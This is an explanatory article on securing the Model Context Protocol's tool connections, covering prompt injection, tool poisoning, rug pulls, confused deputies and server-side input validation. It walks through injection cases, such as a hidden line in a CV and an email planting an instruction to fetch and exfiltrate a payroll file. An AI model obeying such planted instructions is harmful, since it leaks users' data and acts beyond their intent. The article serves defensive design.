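# Security of the protocols that connect language models to external tools

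## How a tool protocol connects a language model to other systems

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look up today's weather, open a file or send an email. Developers get round this limit by placing the model inside an application that does such things for it. The model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the application adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An operation that the model can request is called a tool. A tool protocol is a set of rules for these messages that lets an application find and use tools that other people built. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

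According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model runs nothing itself and never receives a tool's code. It receives a description of what the tool does and what input it takes, and after a call it receives the result. If the code also does something the description omits, the model's input may not reveal it.

### Host, client and server

The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as the chat program Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools, whether it runs on the user's machine or remotely. The client is a component of the host that holds the connection to exactly one server. *Architecture overview*, a page of the official Model Context Protocol documentation, gives the example of Visual Studio Code connecting to the server of Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, and then to a server for files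 on the user's own disk. The editor creates a separate client for each. The file server runs on the user's machine and exchanges messages with the host over standard input and output, while Sentry's server runs on Sentry's platform and communicates over the web.

The host does most of the security work. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for controlling connections, handling user consent and keeping the full conversation. A server gets only the context it needs and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host has so many responsibilities partly because the designers wanted servers to be extremely easy to build.

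That isolation covers what the host sends to the servers, but not what the servers send in. The host gathers the tools of every connected server into one registry for the model, so two servers that cannot see each other's traffic can still place text side by side in the model's context. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The maintainers say the protocol does not cover how an application uses the model or manages that context.

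### One call from start to finish

The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification uses a weather tool as its example. The table shows one call to that tool, with a user's question added at the point where it would occur.

| Step | Text that passes | Who wrote it | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | A request for the server's tools (`tools/list`) | Client software | Server |
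| Define | The name `get_weather`, a description and an input schema | The server's developer | The host, which puts it in the context, and the model, which uses it to choose a tool |
| Ask | A question about the weather in New York | User | Model |
| Propose | The tool's name and the argument "New York" | Model | Host and client |
| Call | The same name and argument (`tools/call`) | Client, from the model's proposal | Server |
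| Return | 72°F, partly cloudy | Server, or the source it drew on | The host, which adds it to the context, and the model |
| Answer | A reply in ordinary language | Model | User |

The server's response to the listing request contains the tool definition. The tool description, "Get current weather information for a location", tells the model what the tool is for. The input schema specifies, in the JSON Schema format, the arguments that the tool accepts. The only argument here is `location`, which is required and must be a string. Software can check a call against the schema without understanding what the call means, so it rejects a missing or numeric location but accepts any string, whether or not it names a place. The schema also describes `location` as "City name or zip code", and the model reads this note too. The definition can also include optional annotations, which are the server's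 own hints about how the tool behaves. The server may change its list of tools later, and in this example the client can reuse its copy for five minutes before asking again.

How the definition reaches the model depends partly on the company that provides the model. The sample client in Model Context Protocol's official tutorial sends Claude the user's question along with the name, description and input schema of every tool. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, Anthropic's software then builds a system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the conversation) from those definitions and any system prompt the application's developer wrote. OpenAI's *Function calling* says that OpenAI inserts the definitions into the system message, in a syntax its models were trained on, and bills them as input. A sentence written by the developer of an outside weather server can therefore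 end up in the same block of text as the application's own instructions.

Descriptions are also meant to steer the model. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, including when the model should and should not use it. The company's example of a poor description is one short sentence stating that the tool gets a stock price. The good version adds which exchanges the tool covers, the currency, the kind of question that should prompt its use and what it will not return. A good description is therefore partly an instruction, and a filter that removed every directive phrase would also remove much of the useful guidance.

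The model's next output is only a proposal until the host's code acts on it. MCP's designers call tools "model-controlled" because the model can select and invoke them automatically. They recommend, but do not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The tutorial's sample client has no such step. It runs each call as soon as the model requests it, for up to ten rounds, and shows the user afterwards which tools it called. The client is teaching code, not a product, but it illustrates how directly a model's output can lead to an action.

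The sample client then copies the text of the weather result into a message with the user's role, labels it as a tool result, and sends the conversation back to Claude. OpenAI's interface keeps tool output separate from user messages. When a call fails, the specification recommends passing the tool's error message to the model, for example that a departure date must be in the future, so that the model can correct the arguments and try again. A server can therefore send text to the model even when it doesn't carry out the requested task.

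### Prompt injection

By the time the user reads the forecast, the model has read the tool's description and its result, neither of which the user or the application's developer wrote. Both are harmless in the weather example, but the message format doesn't ensure this, because both can contain free text.

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then rely on the model's response as though a firm boundary separated the two. Current models enforce no such boundary. They predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including any labels that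 mark one passage as an instruction and another as data. David C gives the example of a program that scores CVs for a recruiter. An applicant hides a line in the CV addressed to the model, and the model may follow it. The applicant has no access to the program, only to a document that it will process. Security specialists call this variant indirect prompt injection.

Both a tool's description and its result can contain prompt injections. Whoever controls the server supplies the description, which usually enters the model's context when the host loads the server's tools, even if the model never calls that tool. Some applications with many tools load a definition only when a search finds it. Researchers call prompt injection in a tool definition "tool poisoning." The result arrives only after a call, but it may contain text from someone with no connection to the server. For example, a legitimate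 email server returns messages sent by strangers. Vetting the server's developer therefore reduces the risk of a malicious description but does little to prevent injections in results.

In either case, the harm depends on what else the model can access. A planted instruction can do little in an application whose only tool fetches the weather. If the application can also send email, the instruction might cause the model to send one. According to David C, the potential impact is the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to the tools.

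### Why developers wanted a shared format

Applications accept text from outside developers in a common format because, without one, each application would need its own connector for every service. Anthropic gave this as the motive for MCP in its launch announcement of November 2024, saying that custom implementations for each new data source made connected systems hard to scale. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (Schlapbach, 2026) gives the example of three applications and three services, which need nine custom connectors but only six connections with a shared protocol, one for each participant. In general, a shared protocol reduces the number for N applications and M services from N×M to N+M. The gap widens quickly, and ten applications and a hundred services would need 110 connections instead of 1,000 connectors.

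Besides a common message format, a model needs a way to learn what an unfamiliar tool is for. Schlapbach traces the use of prose descriptions to Schema-Guided Dialogue, a framework and dataset that Google introduced in 2019. Earlier dialogue systems worked from a fixed list of services and typically needed new training data for each addition. Google's dataset, with over 20,000 conversations in 20 domains, required a model to work from plain-language descriptions in its input, so that one model could handle services that were not in its training data. MCP's tool descriptions, placed in the model's context, likewise let it use a new tool without retraining. A host that left them out to avoid the risk they pose would lose much of this benefit.

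### From plugins to a common standard

OpenAI brought tools to a wide public in 2023, first with ChatGPT plugins and then, in June, with function calling. Willison (2023) described the function-calling cycle in *OpenAI*, a blog note from the day of the June release. A developer sends JSON schemas that define one or more functions, the model returns JSON that describes the function to call, and the developer's code runs it and passes back the result. This is nearly the same as the weather call, and the main difference is who writes the descriptions. With function calling, the developer who built the application normally wrote them too, and the connectors worked with one vendor's products. MCP kept the cycle but let an application receive definitions from someone else's server while it was running.

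Anthropic's first release of MCP included a specification, software development kits (SDKs, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers) and support in Claude Desktop for servers on the user's own machine. It also included ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google announced its support the following month. In December 2025, MCP moved to a neutral owner, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which the Linux Foundation set up with contributions from Anthropic, the payments company Block and OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, also listed AWS, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft among the founding members, at $350,000 each.

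Monthly downloads of the main SDKs had reached close to half a billion by July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's post on that month's release (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a lower figure of more than 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year. Automated build systems fetch the same libraries repeatedly, so downloads indicate development activity better than the number of people using MCP. Anthropic's directory for Claude, which lists over 950 servers used by millions of people every day, gives a more direct sense of the scale.

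The July release also changed the protocol so that each request carries its own protocol version and the client's capabilities, which lets any copy of a server answer it without a record of earlier requests. In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers announced that they aim to release the next version on 30 March 2027 and to publish two releases a year from then on.

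## What earlier computer security says about untrusted input

The standard precaution against untrusted input is input validation, which means checking that data has an allowed form, value and context before acting on it. In a tool protocol, a language model writes the arguments that reach the server. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a model transforms malicious input without sanitising it. The report says one cause of validation failures in MCP servers is the assumption that a well-trained model's output needs less checking than what a stranger types into a web form. The coalition is an industry project whose contributors include staff of Anthropic, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

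A model can copy a file name from a stranger's email into a tool call unchanged. A good model will often ignore a suspicious request, but the server's developer doesn't choose the model. The coalition points out that a host may later switch to a weaker one, and that even capable models make mistakes and can be manipulated. A server should therefore check a model's arguments as strictly as it would check input from the least trustworthy person whose text the model might have read.

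### Checking authority on every request

The case for such checks dates to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They offered principles because nobody had a complete method for building a large system without flaws. Testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and in every case users could write programs that obtained information they had no right to see.

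Three of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles matter most for tool servers. Least privilege gives every program and user only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine when something goes wrong. Complete mediation requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Fail-safe defaults means that a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder favored this default because a mistake in a list of permitted things tends to block a legitimate request, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets a bad request through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

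Least privilege is easy to apply to MCP, since a server that only reads reports needs no right to change them. Complete mediation is harder, because it depends on a reliable way to identify the source of every request. The weather call described earlier contains a tool name and an argument, but no record of which passage in the context led the model to propose it. A call that the user wanted and one that a planted sentence provoked can therefore be identical when they reach the server. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may have changed since. They treated a violation of their principles as a warning that the design needs careful review, and didn't regard the principles as absolute rules.

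Even a system that checks every request can check the wrong party's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler that could write its debugging output to a file they named. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to files there. That directory also held the company's billing file. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission rather than the customer's, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

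Hardy considered the obvious checks and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in its own directory, but that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever the list changed. Hardy concluded that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission.

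Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for a given file. A program with legitimate authority is now called a confused deputy if someone without that authority can induce the program to use it on their behalf. Tymshare first let programs choose explicitly between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it to give the compiler, and typing the file's name would not grant access.

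An MCP server that holds its own database password or service account is in much the same position as the compiler. A related problem arises when servers obtain access tokens for users. Tool arguments are usually names, such as a path or a record number, and a name confers no authority, so the server has to check separately whether the caller may use the thing named.

### Keeping data apart from commands

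SQL injection differs from the Tymshare case in that the input becomes part of a command instead of remaining data. Programs commonly query databases in SQL. If a program builds a query by joining its own text to a visitor's text, the database receives a single string. A visitor can use the right punctuation to end the data early, and the database will treat the rest of the input as part of the command. This can let an attacker read or change the whole database through one field on a web page.

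The usual fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The program writes the query with a placeholder for the visitor's value and supplies the value separately. The value can't change the structure of the query or run as a command, whatever characters it contains, so the program doesn't have to recognise an attack. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre notes that specialists first described SQL injection in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010. They are now rare on websites, but it took a decade of break-ins and data leaks to bring safer defaults.

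An MCP tool that finds a customer by name can use a parameterised query, just as a website does, so that the database treats the name as data whoever or whatever wrote it. The tool loses this protection if it takes an entire SQL statement as its argument, because the model then writes the command as well as the data. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tools that run one prepared statement rather than tools that run any statement they receive.

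Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, gave a more general account, which its proponents call language-theoretic security. They treat a program's valid inputs as a formal language, the set of strings that a grammar can produce. The program should use a parser for that grammar to accept or reject each input before it does anything else. On this view, an SQL injection is a query that is valid for the database on its own but invalid for the database's role in the application.

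This suggests a way to protect a tool that needs to accept queries. The paper describes Dejector, a validator from 2005, which starts with the database's own grammar and a set of known good queries. It removes every rule that those queries don't need and generates a parser from the rest, which rejects any query with a different structure. The parser has to be powerful enough for the language. Several other research teams had used finite-state machines, which cannot match parentheses nested to arbitrary depth. One team said that it did not find such nesting in practice, but Sassaman and colleagues found four functions with that kind of nesting or recursion in the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database.

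They also held that a valid message must fit the grammar and, once recognised, cause a change that the program's logic allows in its current state. For example, a request to delete a record may be well formed even when the sender has no right to delete anything.

### Strict and lenient parsers

Two programs can each check an input carefully and still disagree about what it means. Sassaman and colleagues write the requirement for agreement as D(E(M)) = M, where E is the sender's encoding of a message M and D is the receiver's decoding. When the decoded message differs from M, the receiver may do something the sender did not intend, and an attacker can look for such cases.

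One example involves the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker asked a certificate authority to sign a name containing a null character, which some software treats as the end of a text. The authority read the whole name, which ended in a domain the attacker controlled, and signed it. Some browsers stopped at the null character and read only the first part, the address of a well-known payment company. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, calls this disagreement between programs a parser differential and describes it as one of two common patterns in input-handling bugs. The other is a check too weak to confirm what the program assumes about its input.

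For simple formats, software can determine whether two grammars describe the same language. For nondeterministic context-free languages and more complex formats, the problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle it in every case. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to use the simplest format that meets their needs. They also argue against relying on a separate monitor to protect a weak program, because the monitor has to interpret each input exactly as the program does. This is a reason to put the decisive check in an MCP deployment in the server that carries out the action, even if a filter in front of it also inspects the traffic.

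Strict parsing conflicts with the robustness principle, a famous piece of internet engineering advice that a program should follow the standard closely in the messages it sends but tolerate faults in the messages it receives. Sassaman and colleagues object that tolerating faults makes it easier for systems to work together but makes parsing less consistent, which weakens security. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) took a more qualified view in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees internet standards. They consider robustness against software defects and attacks necessary, but no longer consider it best practice in all scenarios to tolerate input that a specification doesn't provide for. Robustness against attacks already means that invalid input must not give a sender access to data, so even the older advice gives no reason to skip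 an authority check.

Thomson and Schinazi are mainly concerned with how tolerating errors affects a protocol over time. If existing programs tolerate an error, new programs can contain the same error and still work, and eventually everyone has to support it. For instance, some web servers dropped a connection if the opening message of the encryption protocol TLS ended with an empty extension. These servers were so common that client developers had to avoid sending such messages, although the standard allowed them. Where developers can update their software, Thomson and Schinazi prefer clear rejection of faulty input, with an error message that helps the sender fix the fault. They allow exceptions, such as formats that non-experts write by hand. Their document had broad but not unanimous approval on the board because of concerns about how widely the advice applies.

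Rejecting invalid input should cause less inconvenience with tools than it did on the early internet, because a model can often correct a rejected call without a programmer's help. A server that instead accepts an invalid call by inferring its intended meaning adds little convenience and may act on a request that nobody made.

### Five checks for a tool that reads a file

Suppose a company runs an MCP server for its internal reports. The server offers a tool that takes one argument, `path`, and returns the text of a file in the folder `/srv/reports`. Before it returns anything, the server should make five checks, in this order.

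| Check | Question to settle | Can the input schema express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Is `path` a string? | Yes |
| Length | Is it between 1 and 200 characters long? | Yes |
| Canonical path | Which one file does the path lead to? | No, because the answer depends on what is on the disk |
| Permitted directory | Is that file inside `/srv/reports`? | Only for the text of the path, not for the file it leads to |
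| Caller's right | May this person read this file now? | No |

The first two checks take little computation and stop obviously bad input before it reaches later code. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends checking for malformed input, missing fields and excessive size, any of which can make a server unstable or help an attacker.

The third is necessary because many strings can lead to the same file. A path can include steps up to a parent folder, and a link stored in one folder can point to a file in another. The server has the operating system follow these steps and links and return a single absolute path, called the canonical path. A pattern in the schema could ban parent-folder steps, but it couldn't detect a link, because links exist only on the disk.

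Checking the directory makes sense only after that. If the server compared the original string with `/srv/reports`, it would approve one reading of the path and the operating system might open another, which is a parser differential inside a single machine. The server should also compare whole folder names, because `/srv/reports-old` begins with the same characters as `/srv/reports`.

The last check depends on who is calling. Suppose Ana, who works in sales, asks for the payroll report. The path is a short string that leads to a file inside the permitted folder, so it passes the first four checks, but Ana has no right to read the file. The name of Tymshare's billing file would have passed similar checks, since the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The server must therefore apply Ana's rights, not those of its own account. It can do this by having the operating system open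 the file under Ana's identity. The server should repeat the check on every call, because Ana's rights may change if she changes jobs. It should also apply the check to the file it has opened, because someone could replace a file or a link between the check and the reading.

If any check fails or can't finish, the server refuses the request. The company can also run the server under an account that can read only `/srv/reports`, so a bug in the directory check doesn't expose the rest of the machine. The NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI recommend isolating servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. The coalition warns that ordinary software containers, a common way to package MCP servers, are not a strong security boundary by themselves.

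If the company has only a dozen reports, a different design removes some of the work. The schema can list the report names as the only allowed values, and the server can keep its own table matching each name to a file, so the caller can't supply a path. This follows the advice to keep an input language as simple as possible, though the server still has to check whether Ana may read the report she chose.

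The NSA describes a math tool in which the formula and the answer both look valid, but an attacker alters a separate "context" argument to make the tool read or write files. The agency therefore advises developers to validate arguments against the setting in which the tool will use them, as well as a schema and an expected range.

### Why a schema-valid call still needs checking

Some model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, can force a model's tool calls to match the input schema. As the model writes, software rules out any token that would break the schema. This prevents most wrong types and missing fields and saves the time wasted on failed calls. It might seem to make the server's own validation redundant, at least for what the schema can express.

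The constraint operates on the model provider's side, however, and the server receives ordinary JSON with no proof of how it was produced. Another host may use a model without the constraint, and an attacker who can reach the server may send a request without using a model. The schema may also be out of date, since the client in the earlier weather example could reuse its copy for five minutes. The server therefore has to repeat even the type and length checks, and the MCP specification requires servers to validate tool inputs.

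A schema describes only the form of a call. A request for the payroll report satisfies the schema whether or not the user is allowed to read the file. A model constrained to produce valid arguments will produce them for harmful requests as well as useful ones.

Even a complete set of server checks can't establish whether a user wanted the file that her application requests. Suppose that Ana moves to the payroll department and gains the right to read the payroll file. She asks her assistant to summarise an email from outside the company, and the email contains a planted instruction to fetch that file. If the model follows the instruction, the call passes all five checks, because Ana's own application is requesting a file that she is allowed to read. If the application can also send email, it may then send the contents outside the company. The checks still keep the manipulated model away from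 every file that Ana can't read.

### Why prompts have no parameterised query

A database engine handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces the difference. Some ARM processors do something comparable in hardware, with tags that record what each piece of memory is for. A language model has no such difference to enforce, so marking an email as data can't guarantee that the model won't treat it as instructions. David C argues that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced developers to expect a similar cure.

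When ordinary software handles an MCP message, a JSON parser can identify exactly where a tool description or an email begins and ends. Those boundaries are no longer enforced once the host places the text in the model's context.

A better validator wouldn't solve this, because no grammar separates instructions from data in ordinary language. "Send the report to the finance team" is an instruction if Ana writes it, but information if it appears in the minutes of a meeting she wants summarised. Tool descriptions are even harder to validate, because even legitimate ones are partly instructions.

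Validation can help where free text isn't necessary. A weather server could return the temperature as a number and the conditions as one of ten permitted words. If the host enforced this format, an attacker couldn't insert a sentence. This doesn't work for email, documents or web pages, because their free text is what makes them useful.

David C lists three research approaches: detecting injection attempts, training models to give priority to real instructions, and marking for the model which passages are data. He thinks they can make attacks harder, but that each tries to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for preferring permission to exclusion applies here, since a gap in such a list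 may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

David C concludes that developers should treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could propose a design that removed the compiler's confusion, but David C expects the risk with language models to remain, so he advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. Ordinary code, not the model, should restrict the system's actions. He likes a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads information from some party keeps only that party's privileges. Under this rule, Ana's assistant would lose access to the payroll tool while it read an email from a stranger. The rule is simple, but it removes much of the appeal of such assistants, which is that they can read incoming messages and act on them with the user's own access. Where a system can't tolerate the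 remaining risk, David C suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model.

This argument is based on how current models work and doesn't prove that no model could ever separate instructions from data. David C says only that there is a good chance the problem will never have a complete fix. Either way, the argument applies to anyone who deploys a tool today, because they have to use current models.

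### How recent guidance divides familiar threats from new ones

In guidance published in May 2026, the NSA says that authentication, authorisation and input validation are still necessary, but that established defences do not adequately address the new risks that arise when models act through tools. It gives three examples. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, can call new tools while it is running. One agent may accept another's output without checking it. Long or overlapping contexts can leak or mix information between tasks. The NSA says that developers can't patch these problems at a single interface and need to consider the whole system, from protocol design to long-term monitoring.

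Much of the NSA's practical advice is familiar. It tells organisations to separate sensitive data from public tools, validate arguments, sandbox servers, sign messages, keep logs and install security updates. Its advice on tool output is more specific to language models. It recommends treating each output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a vetted component, and checking it for hidden instructions. One filter it suggests is a scan for disallowed keywords, the kind of measure that David C warns about. Such a scan may catch a crude attempt and alert the operators, but it can't be relied on to protect a sensitive tool, because an attacker can easily rephrase a sentence. The NSA also cautions that security proxies designed for MCP are still immature. Its guidance refers to the November 2025 version of the specification and so predates the changes of July 2026.

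The Coalition for Secure AI offers a more detailed division in its paper of January 2026. It sorts 34 threats into three tiers, according to how closely each is tied to MCP:

- Seven are specific to MCP. They include tool poisoning, malicious instructions in the data that a server retrieves, and developers who rely on the model to use an overly powerful tool safely.
- Eight are known threats that MCP changes or amplifies, among them prompt injection and users who approve requests out of habit.
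- Nineteen are conventional, such as stolen credentials, command injection and access to files outside the intended folder.

By this count, security teams already know how to address more than half of the threats. The count doesn't show how often each threat occurs or how much damage it does, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, the MCP-specific tier includes impersonation and servers with deceptively similar names, both of which are long-standing problems outside MCP.

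The paper also groups the threats into twelve categories by cause, two of which correspond to the file example and the email example. The first covers failures of input validation, such as accepting a path that leads outside the permitted folder, and the second covers the failure to distinguish data from instructions. For the first, the coalition recommends specific remedies, including lists of allowed values, canonical paths and parameterised queries. For the second, it recommends filtering, guardrails and isolation of the context, which reduce the risk without removing its cause.

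Command injection, in which an attacker gets a server to run system commands, appears in both categories. A planted sentence may cause the model to make a call, and its arguments may then exploit a missing check in the server. No known method reliably prevents the first step, but ordinary validation of the arguments can stop the second.

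## How the specification treats tool definitions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification assigns input validation to the server. In the version of 28 July 2026, the *Tools* page ends with one list of security duties for servers and another for clients. The servers' duties are marked MUST, which in internet standards means an absolute requirement. The clients' duties are marked SHOULD, which means a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason. The last column of the table shows who could notice if a program neglected a duty.

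| Duty | Falls on | Strength | Who could notice neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate all tool inputs | Server | MUST | The server's operator, or a tester who sends faulty calls |
| Control access | Server | MUST | The operator, or a tester who has accounts with different rights |
| Limit the rate of calls | Server | MUST | The operator, or anyone who sends many calls |
| Sanitise tool outputs | Server | MUST | The operator, and to some extent anyone who reads the outputs |
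| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD | The user, but not the server |
| Show the user a call's inputs before sending them | Client | SHOULD | The user, but not the server |
| Validate results before the model reads them | Client | SHOULD | The host's developer |
| Set time limits on calls and keep logs for audit | Client | SHOULD | The host's developer, or the organisation that runs the host |

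The server's duties mainly protect the service and its data from bad callers. They do little for a user who has connected a malicious server, because its operator can ignore them all. That user depends on the client for protection, but a host can run every call without asking the user and still conform to the specification. The specification lets developers offer tools through any kind of interface, so the same protocol can serve a chat program or an unattended overnight job.

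Some requirements for clients are absolute. For example, clients must reject an icon whose address uses an unsafe scheme such as `javascript:`, and they must not automatically fetch a schema from the network. Ordinary software can apply both rules without interpreting what any text means, but it can't as easily determine whether an operation is "sensitive" or whether a result is safe for a model to read.

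The requirement that servers sanitise outputs has a similar difficulty, and the page doesn't define "sanitise". On a website, sanitising usually means removing or escaping the characters that a browser would treat as code. No such set of characters exists for a language model, so the developer of a server that returns people's emails can't tell when the output has been sanitised enough.

The March 2025 specification, as reproduced by the MCP server directory Glama (2025), states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles. The project has since introduced conformance tests. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) that changes observable protocol behaviour can't become final without a test scenario. Its supporters must also match every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal to a check or a documented exclusion. Recommendations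 for hardening an implementation are exempt. A test program can send a malformed request and check which error comes back, but it can't determine from the messages whether a host showed anyone a dialog.

### A free-text field among checked ones

The *Tools* page lists seven fields in a tool definition: name, title, description, icons, input schema, output schema and annotations. Software can check several of these against a rule. Names should use only certain characters, schemas must be valid JSON Schema, and icons must come from an HTTPS address or be embedded in the definition. The page does not limit the description's length or form.

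The specification defines a tool's description field as a "human-readable description of functionality", although its most important reader is the model. The title is a separate, optional field for display. A host could therefore ask a person for approval showing only the title "Weather Information Provider", while giving the model a much longer description that the person never sees.

The free text is useful because it can express things that a schema can't. In their advice on tools that store data between calls, the maintainers suggest that a shopping server state in its description that baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity. The model can then consider this when deciding whether to create a basket. The expiry time doesn't affect whether a call is well formed, so it is irrelevant to a JSON Schema validator.

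The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it has no equivalent rule for descriptions. Such a rule would be hard to apply because a client can ignore an annotation or an icon and still use the tool, but without the description, the model has to infer what the tool does from its name and schema alone.

An input schema may also restrict very little. By default, JSON Schema permits fields that the schema doesn't mention, so the `get_weather` schema accepts any number of extra arguments unless the developer sets `additionalProperties: false`. The maintainers recommend this setting for tools that take no arguments, though they also allow a schema that accepts any object.

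Another example on the page is `execute_sql`, a tool that takes a region and a complete SQL query, both as plain strings. The schema checks only that the query is a string. The example illustrates a feature for routing requests, but the Coalition for Secure AI advises against this kind of tool.

### Full JSON Schema and outside references

The July revision lets a tool's schemas use every keyword in the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, including those for conditions and alternatives, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A flight-booking tool, for instance, can require a return date only for round trips, and software can enforce that rule. Without conditions, a developer might make the return date optional and explain the rule in the description, where a client couldn't check it.

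More expressive schemas are also harder to process safely. A schema with many nested alternatives can take a long time to evaluate, and since the server supplies the schema, a malicious server could use one to tie up the client. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) recommends limits, such as on schema depth, the number of subschemas or the time spent on each validation.

JSON Schema has several versions, called dialects, and validators that assume different dialects could disagree about whether a call is valid. This would be another parser differential, like the one behind the forged website certificate described earlier. A schema that doesn't name its dialect therefore uses 2020-12, which every client and server must support. If a schema names a dialect that a program doesn't support, the program must return an error.

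The JSON Schema in a tool definition can contain a `$ref`, which points to a definition elsewhere, possibly at a web address. If clients followed such references automatically, a server could choose an address inside the user's company network and have the client request it from behind the firewall. The file at an outside address could also change while the tool definition stayed the same.

The *Overview* page forbids clients and servers from fetching network references automatically. A developer may offer fetching as an option, but it must be off by default. The maintainers recommend restricting it to a list of permitted hosts, or at least blocking private and local addresses, along with size limits, time limits and logs. If a schema fails to validate because an outside reference is missing, the program should reject the schema rather than treat the missing part as allowing anything. This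 follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page is weaker, since it lists compliance with the reference rules among the things that clients only SHOULD do.

A schema can also require the client to copy an argument into an HTTP header, which the `x-mcp-header` setting names. Load balancers and firewalls read the headers of a web request first, so they can route a call by region without opening the message body. The header's name can't contain line breaks, which in HTTP could end one header and begin another. Clients that connect over HTTP must drop any tool that breaks these rules but keep the server's valid tools.

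Each copied value appears in both the header and the body, so a firewall could approve the value in the header while the server acts on a different one in the body. The specification defines an error for mismatched headers. In the roadmap updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers list the need for servers to cross-check duplicated data among the problems they want to address. Every intermediary that handles the request can also see the header values, so the maintainers advise developers not to mark passwords or personal data for copying.

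### Tool lists that change

A server may change its tools at any time. This lets a company add a tool or correct a description without asking users to update anything, but the definition a user approved may differ from the one the model reads a week later. Researchers call a harmful change after approval a "rug pull".

The specification's rules for changing lists are meant to keep clients' copies current. A server that has declared support for change notifications should send one to subscribed clients when its list changes. Every server must also supply a lifetime in milliseconds with each list, during which the client may reuse its copy. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) describes this lifetime as a hint, because the list may change before the time is up. A notification makes the stored copy stale immediately.

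In *TTL for List Results*, McCaffrey (2026), one of MCP's core maintainers, gave the reasons for adding the lifetime. Many clients and servers have trouble keeping open the long-lived connections that notifications use. Even a simple server whose tools almost never changed had to support notifications to keep its clients current. Clients also had no way to tell a list that changed daily from one that changed every second. McCaffrey noted that the web and the internet's address system have long used similar lifetimes.

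McCaffrey considers one security risk in her proposal, which is that a malicious or misconfigured server could set an excessively long lifetime and cause clients to keep an outdated list. She judged the risk minimal because a client can ignore the hint. That is fair for outdated lists, but it doesn't cover a client that promptly receives a new and harmful description. Neither the *Tools* page nor the *Caching* page requires the host to ask the user again when a definition changes.

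A host can add this protection itself by saving the definition the user approved and comparing it with each new version. The July rules make the comparison somewhat easier because servers should now list unchanged tools in the same order every time. The maintainers introduced the fixed order for efficiency, since model providers can reuse earlier processing when a prompt begins with identical text. They also plan to support ETags, version labels that web servers attach to content. These would help a client notice ordinary updates. A malicious server could keep the old label on new text, so a host checking for tampering would still have to compare the text.

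The tool list also no longer varies between connections or as a side effect of other requests. It may still vary with the caller's access rights, so a server can hide tools the caller isn't allowed to use. A security team that inspects a server with its own account may therefore see different tools than an employee does.

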